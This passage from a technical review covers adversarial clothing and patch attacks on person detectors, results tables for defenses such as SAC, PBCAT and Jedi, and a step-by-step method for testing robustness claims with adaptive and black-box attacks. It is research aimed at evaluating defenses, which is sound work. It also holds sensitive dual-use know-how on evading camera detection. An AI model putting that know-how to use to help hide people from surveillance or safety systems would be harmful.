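| FNC | 89.05 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 5.97 |

For the physical test, two actors wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 4 meters from the camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector had no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The table gives success rates in percent, so lower is better for the defense. Each column is a set of clothes, named after the model it was made to fool.

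| Defense | Undefended detector | Adversarially trained detector | FNC | Ensemble of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
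| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |

The ensemble clothes, the single set in the paper's title, hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames (96.06% in the abstract) and from every defended detector in at least 64.84%. Local gradient smoothing and IDBD had worked fairly well against the clothes made for the undefended detector, but they failed against the ensemble clothes, even though neither defense was part of the ensemble.

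The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, or 64 per actor. Neighboring video frames look alike, so small differences between defenses mean little. The overall result holds under other conditions. The ensemble clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defense when seen from the front. The defenses did best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. Most also did better at longer distances, but the clothes' success rate, averaged over all angles, never fell below 20%.

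### When finding the patch erases the person

Removal works because the detector can recognize an object from the parts the patch leaves uncovered. A patterned shirt and trousers leave only the head, hands and feet uncovered. If the localizer misses the clothing, the pattern reaches the detector and hides the person. If it finds all of the clothing, the fill step removes most of the person, and the detector misses them because too little is left to recognize.

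The tables show signs of both failures. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector on all four sets of printed clothes. They almost certainly marked little or nothing in those frames, which isn't surprising for localizers trained on small patches.

On the computer-generated people, SAC did respond, but to the wrong clothes. A random pattern barely affected the undefended detector, which scored 88.52, but adding SAC lowered the score to 48.46. The segmenter probably mistook the random pattern for patches, so the black fill covered the people wearing it. Jedi may have done something similar in the physical test by painting background over the wearer. That would explain why, on two sets of clothes, the person went undetected more often with Jedi than with no defense, by 16 and 19 points.

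Shape completion makes the damage worse. Suppose the clothing fills 60 by 150 pixels and SAC's segmenter marks it perfectly. By hand calculation with the COCO sizes, no square passes until the fourth limit, 0.691, which allows squares 125 pixels wide. Together these squares cover about 200 by 170 pixels, more than three times the area of the clothing, and leave little of the person visible except part of the head.

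A mask that followed the edge of the clothing exactly might avoid the problem, because a black fill would leave the outline of someone dressed in black, which a detector might still recognize as a person. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a mask, and the defenses they did test are poorly suited to producing one. NAPGuard draws boxes, SAC's completion step adds squares, and Jedi fills the region with colors from around it.

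### Training the detector to see past the pattern

The alternative is to leave the pattern in the image and train the detector to find the person anyway. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, do this through adversarial training with two kinds of change to the training images. The first is a square patch placed randomly inside an object's bounding box. They divide the patch into 64 smaller squares and alter only the half where the gradient is largest, since changes there affect the detector most. The second is noise over the whole image, limited to 4/255 of the pixel range and too faint to see.

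Li and colleagues tested the defense on Faster R-CNN against one patch attack and two clothing attacks, and report that all three were adaptive. AdvPatch puts a patch on each person. AdvTexture is the repeating pattern from Hu and colleagues, and AdvCaT imitates camouflage. The table gives AP for the "person" class. The clothing attacks were tested on computer-generated people.

| Defense | Clean INRIA images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
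|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

No removal defense scored above 2.3 on the clothing attacks. PBCAT scored 60.2 and 56.4 on them and lost 0.8 points on clean images. Training on faint noise, which uses no patches, also did far better on clothing than the defenses designed for patches.

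Neither ingredient of PBCAT is enough alone. Training on square patches without the noise gave APs of 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 on the three attacks, and the first was no better than with no defense. Adding the noise raised the APs to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5, and choosing squares by gradient gave most of the remaining gain on clothing. Enlarging the training patches made the results worse. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from, which is also a problem for defenses that remove patches.

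The adaptive test is easier to trust for PBCAT than for SAC or Jedi. PBCAT adds no threshold or fill step, so the attacker can use ordinary gradients. For SAC and Jedi, which remove patches, Li and colleagues say only that they modified the code to run adaptive attacks. A weak attack would inflate these defenses' scores, so it could not explain why they are near zero on clothing.

The advantage over removal is also smaller on other detectors. On FCOS, a single-pass detector, PBCAT's AP was 58.0 on AdvPatch, 4 points above no defense, and 26.0 on AdvCaT. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, its AP was 16.8 on AdvTexture. Unlike SAC, PBCAT needs a separate training run for each detector, which took 38 to 48 hours on eight GPUs. It also needs a feature extractor that has already been adversarially trained. Li and colleagues found none for the YOLO detectors, so they left those detectors out.

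The most important gap is that Li and colleagues report no test of PBCAT against clothing with unrestricted patterns. AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, while Zhang and colleagues let the pattern take any form. The Li and Zhang papers both include a detector adversarially trained on faint noise, apparently the same model. It scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two restricted patterns but 5.97 against the unrestricted one, so PBCAT might also lose much of its advantage against unrestricted clothes. The two papers share three authors, one of whom also worked on AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so other groups have yet to confirm these results. Newer defenses also address clothing, including *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026).

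Printing usually weakens an attack, so Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient, but a defense's digital results don't always carry over to printed clothing. Jedi had the highest AP of nine defenses, 17.24, against the digital version of the ensemble clothes, but ranked fifth against the printed ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute its digital result to unrealistic rendering. The physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. The PBCAT-trained detector found the wearer in most frames and the undefended one often didn't, but Li and colleagues give no counts.

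## How to check a claim of robustness

Most inventors of the defenses in the earlier sections ran an adaptive attack, and several of those defenses later failed against a better one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider group of defenses against adversarial examples in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They took thirteen defenses from then-recent machine-learning conferences, almost all with a published adaptive test, and brought the accuracy of every one below its published figure, in most cases to the level of an undefended model. They needed no new techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

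Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly does so with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable components. On 10 of 24 defenses, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks, and it did about as well or better on the rest. But tools like AutoAttack don't apply directly to defenses that detect adversarial examples, so anyone judging a localizer still has to build much of the attack by hand.

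### The order of the tests

1. Write down what the attacker may do and what counts as success.
2. Attack the undefended model.
3. Run the patches from step 2 through the defense. This is the non-adaptive test.
4. Attack the localizer alone.
5. Attack the whole pipeline, starting from random patches and from the best patches so far.
6. Repeat the attack without gradients, and with patches made against a similar defense.
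7. For each image, keep the most harmful patch from all the runs and compute the score from those.
8. Measure performance on clean images and running time.

Step 1 is to establish the threat model. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and nobody can prove a claim of robustness wrong without one. For a patch, the capabilities are its size, shape, number and placement, any limits on its colors, and whether the attacker can tailor it to each image. SAC's main tests assume one square patch per image at a random location, with no limits on its colors, and an attacker who has full knowledge of the defense.

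Only an attack within the threat model can refute a claim of robustness. The printed clothes of Zhang and colleagues cover far more of a person than SAC's square patches, so they show where SAC stops being useful. The joint attack by Feng, Jha and Prakash used the same dataset and patch size as SAC, so it counts against the original result.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and if nobody can extract it by querying the system. The fresh noise that DIFFender draws for each image meets both conditions, but a segmenter's weights fail the first because replacing them takes hours of training.

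Step 2 also tests the attack code. In one of the thirteen papers, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and more than 32% with another, although the success rates for these two losses usually differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that it left out PGD's sign operation.

An attack on the localizer alone can always succeed trivially with a patch that copies the pixels underneath it. Step 4 is useful when the attacker starts from the harmful patches of step 2, changes them until the localizer stops marking them, and records how much harm remains. The attacker can lower the patch probabilities directly or imitate clean data. One of the thirteen defenses rejected images whose class scores changed too much under random noise, and its inventors claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose class scores, averaged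 over the noise, matched those of a clean image from another class, and the defense caught none of them. An attacker could similarly make a segmenter's internal features at the patch match those of ordinary background.

For step 5, Tramèr and colleagues recommend the simplest loss whose increase always brings the attack closer to success. Another of the thirteen defenses had a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. The inventors' attack targeted the detectors for all the wrong classes, though only the one for the predicted class mattered. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A patch attacker wastes effort in the same way by lowering probabilities that are already under the localizer's threshold.

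Step 7 can greatly change the result. Suppose two attacks each fool a defended classifier on 30 of 100 images, and 10 of those images are the same. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% against an attacker who tries both. An object detector's mAP is computed over all the images together, so the evaluator picks the worst patch for each image, judged by the detector's loss with the defense in place, and computes mAP once on that set. If the threat model allows only a universal patch, the attacker can't choose a different patch for each image, so the evaluator should use the single worst patch for all of them.

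Clean performance should include the share of erased pixels that belonged to no patch, since those errors may not show up in AP. Running time determines which uses are possible. SAC was the fastest of the nine defenses that Zheng and colleagues timed, at 44 milliseconds per image, or about 23 images per second. That is too slow to process every frame of ordinary video on their hardware.

### The adaptive attack is no stronger than the plain one

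An attacker who knows the defense can always use the non-adaptive patch, so the adaptive attack should do at least as much damage, and usually much more. If the two attacks do about the same damage, either the defense leaves almost nothing to exploit or the adaptive attack isn't working.

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated a defense called Mixup Inference, which blends each input with random other images and averages the model's answers. The underlying model had 42.5% accuracy under attack. With the defense, its inventors measured 63.4% against a non-adaptive attack and about 57% against their adaptive one. Their adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each made with a poor gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the model without the defense.

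The tests of DIFFender raised the same flag, since a sticker attack that ignored the defense did more damage than either adaptive attack.

Comparing the defended score with the score obtained using the true patch mask helps to tell a strong defense from a weak attack. If the two scores are close under a non-adaptive attack, the localizer's errors lower the score very little, which explains a good non-adaptive result. An equally good result under an adaptive attack still needs the other checks.

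### More steps and restarts change nothing

The evaluator should plot the score against the number of attack steps, for example 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000. A working attack lowers the score quickly and then levels off. If the score is still falling at the end, the attack stopped too early. If the score is flat from the beginning, the gradient is usually useless.

When more attack steps stop lowering accuracy, the attack may have converged or it may be stuck. Against the defense with one detector per class, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used 10 restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. They took this as a sign of convergence because the defense was simple and gave no reason to suspect masked gradients. The loss curve can also help distinguish the two cases. On a defense with a very jagged loss, they saw the loss jump up and down, and PGD seemed to find adversarial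 examples by chance.

Patch removal can produce a flat line when the attacker replaces the whole defense with the identity in the backward pass and the mask covers the entire patch. Each pixel then drifts to 0 or 1, as explained earlier, which takes at most 100 steps of size 0.01. Further steps change nothing, and every restart ends with the same patch. An evaluator who sees identical patches from different random starts should suspect this problem.

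Athalye and colleagues add that an attack with many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. If it doesn't, the longer attack is probably stuck.

### A larger patch does less harm

Let $S$ be a square region of the image and $L$ a larger square that contains it. Let $\mathcal X(S)$ be all the images an attacker can make by changing only the pixels in $S$. An attacker who controls $L$ can leave the pixels outside $S$ as they were, so every image in $\mathcal X(S)$ is also in $\mathcal X(L)$. For any measure of harm $J$, including one that runs the full defense,

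$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal X(L)}J(x')\ \ge\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal X(S)}J(x')$$

If the larger patch does less harm in a test, the attack missed a patch that the smaller test had already found.

The argument applies only to a patch that is made for each image and can take any color. A universal patch can't copy the surroundings of every image, and a printed patch can imitate them only roughly, so a larger patch of either kind may be weaker. The argument also doesn't apply to a non-adaptive attack, which is optimized against the undefended model rather than the defended pipeline.

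When patches are placed at random, the argument needs one more step, because the two patches in a test usually don't overlap. In an image 500 pixels wide, the left edge of a 100-pixel patch lies between 0 and 400, and that of a 75-pixel patch between 0 and 425. If we pair a large patch at position $u$ with a small one at $1.0625u$, the small patch always lies inside the large one. When $u$ is uniformly distributed from 0 to 400, the small patch's position is uniformly distributed from 0 to 425. The same works vertically. Averaged over many random placements, the larger patch still can't be weaker, though it can look weaker by chance when there are only a few.

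A final check is to enlarge the patch until it covers the whole image. Athalye and colleagues expect an attack without limits to succeed every time, so any score well above zero at that size comes from a failed attack.

### An audit of SAC's published results

Liu and colleagues report the spread of their scores, which makes these checks possible. The table gives mAP on COCO by patch width in pixels, with the standard deviation over three rounds of random locations.

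| | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.8 ± 1.0 | 14.4 ± 0.6 | 9.9 ± 0.5 |
| SAC, non-adaptive attack | 45.7 ± 0.3 | 45.0 ± 0.6 | 40.7 ± 1.0 |
| SAC, adaptive attack | 43.6 ± 0.9 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 39.2 ± 0.7 |
| SAC without shape completion, adaptive attack | 41.5 ± 0.2 | 40.5 ± 0.6 | 36.6 ± 0.1 |

The adaptive attack is barely stronger than the non-adaptive one at all three patch sizes, which is the first warning sign. The size check gives a weaker signal. When the patch grows from 75 to 100 pixels, the undefended detector loses 5.4 points, while the score with SAC under adaptive attack rises by 0.4.

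That rise is within the noise. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.9^2+0.3^2)/3}$, or about 0.55, so the true score could easily fall by half a point. The scores also fall steadily as the patch grows on xView, and on COCO without shape completion.

Shape completion helps most at 100 pixels, where it raises the score by 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 at the other sizes. The saved images used to train the segmenter all had 100-pixel patches, so the segmenter may mark that size more completely and leave the attacker less gradient to work with. This could explain why the attack does poorly at that size, but it can't make SAC more robust there than at 75 pixels, because the best attacker would then change only a 75-pixel square within the 100-pixel area.

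The tests with SSD as the detector give a clearer case. Under the MIM attack, SAC's score rises from 37.9 ± 0.2 at 75 pixels to 38.5 ± 0.1 at 100, more than four times the standard error. The undefended score falls from 17.6 to 10.4 over the same range. Liu and colleagues say they use only adaptive attacks after their main comparison, so this one is presumably adaptive. If so, it failed to find the more harmful patches that exist at 100 pixels.

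Even if the rise were certain, it would prove little about how badly SAC can fail, because it would show only that the attack fell short by at least the size of the rise, 0.4 or 0.6 points. The evidence for a much larger shortfall is the joint attack, which reached 6.2 on COCO with patches of 100 pixels.

Several runs would settle what the table leaves open:

- Place each 100-pixel patch around the 75-pixel patch for the same image, start from the smaller patch's pixels, and keep whichever does more harm. If the score then drops noticeably at 100 pixels, the original attack was too weak.
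- Repeat the original test with more random locations. At the reported spread, a difference of 0.4 needs about 23 rounds to reach twice its standard error. Nested locations should need fewer.
- Run 2,000 and 10,000 steps with several restarts at each size. A score that keeps falling would show that 200 steps were too few.
- Train a segmenter on 75-pixel patches. If the best score moves to 75 pixels, the training size is the likely cause.
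- Run the combined loss at all three sizes, which tests the main claim and not only the small rise.

The evaluator should first attack with each patch size independently. A larger patch that does worse than a smaller one suggests that the attack is poorly optimized. Starting every large patch from the best small one gives a more accurate final score, but it removes this warning sign.

### A gradient-free or transferred attack wins

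An attacker with the model's weights can do anything an attacker without them can, so if an attack without gradients does more damage than the gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defense with a jagged loss. The defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy for their adversarially trained version, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps and some transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations per step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. They note that attacks using only a model's scores can match or beat gradient attacks when a defense masks its gradients.

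The earlier example of a single gray pixel shows why. The exact gradient at 0.8 is 0, even though the mask uncovers the pixel at 0.6. If an attacker samples random values around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2.3% of them fall at or below 0.6, and the attacker can detect the jump in the output from any one of those.

A transferred patch is made by attacking a substitute model, such as a segmenter that the attacker trained. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* explains that transfer appeals to attackers because it avoids repeated queries that might raise an alarm, which isn't a concern for an evaluator. Tramèr and colleagues found that transfer attacks take little compute but are weak, with even the best usually succeeding less than half the time. They therefore can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy, and a failed transfer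 is only weak evidence of robustness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defenses against black-box attackers of different strengths, because a defense that fails against a white-box attacker might still stop a weaker one.

Patch attacks that use only a detector's boxes and confidence scores have improved. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents one called PatchBandit. In each round, it chooses a location, tries random variations of the patch, and shifts the patch's pixel values toward the variations that lowered the detector's confidence. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. An attack counts as successful if the confidence in the image's top class drops by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or lower.

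PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. The paper reports a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5 in its results table but 49 elsewhere in the text. Both figures are far below the 110,000 queries used by an earlier score-only attack.

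MohajerAnsari and colleagues ran PatchBandit on detectors without a defense, and their list of earlier patch attacks includes no result against a localizer. The nearest test is the sticker search in DIFFender's evaluation, which didn't take the defenses into account. Unmodified, PatchBandit would probably do badly against SAC because it starts from random noise, which a segmenter trained on noisy patches is likely to mark. As long as the mask covers the whole patch, changing the patch's colors doesn't change the detector's scores, and moving or enlarging the patch only moves or enlarges the black square.

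An evaluator can avoid this by starting the patch as a copy of the pixels it covers, which the localizer is unlikely to mark, and by adding the localizer's probabilities to the score. At 1,000 queries per image, testing SAC this way would take about 44 seconds per image, or 12 hours for 1,000 images. The same test of DIFFender would take more than four months on one machine.
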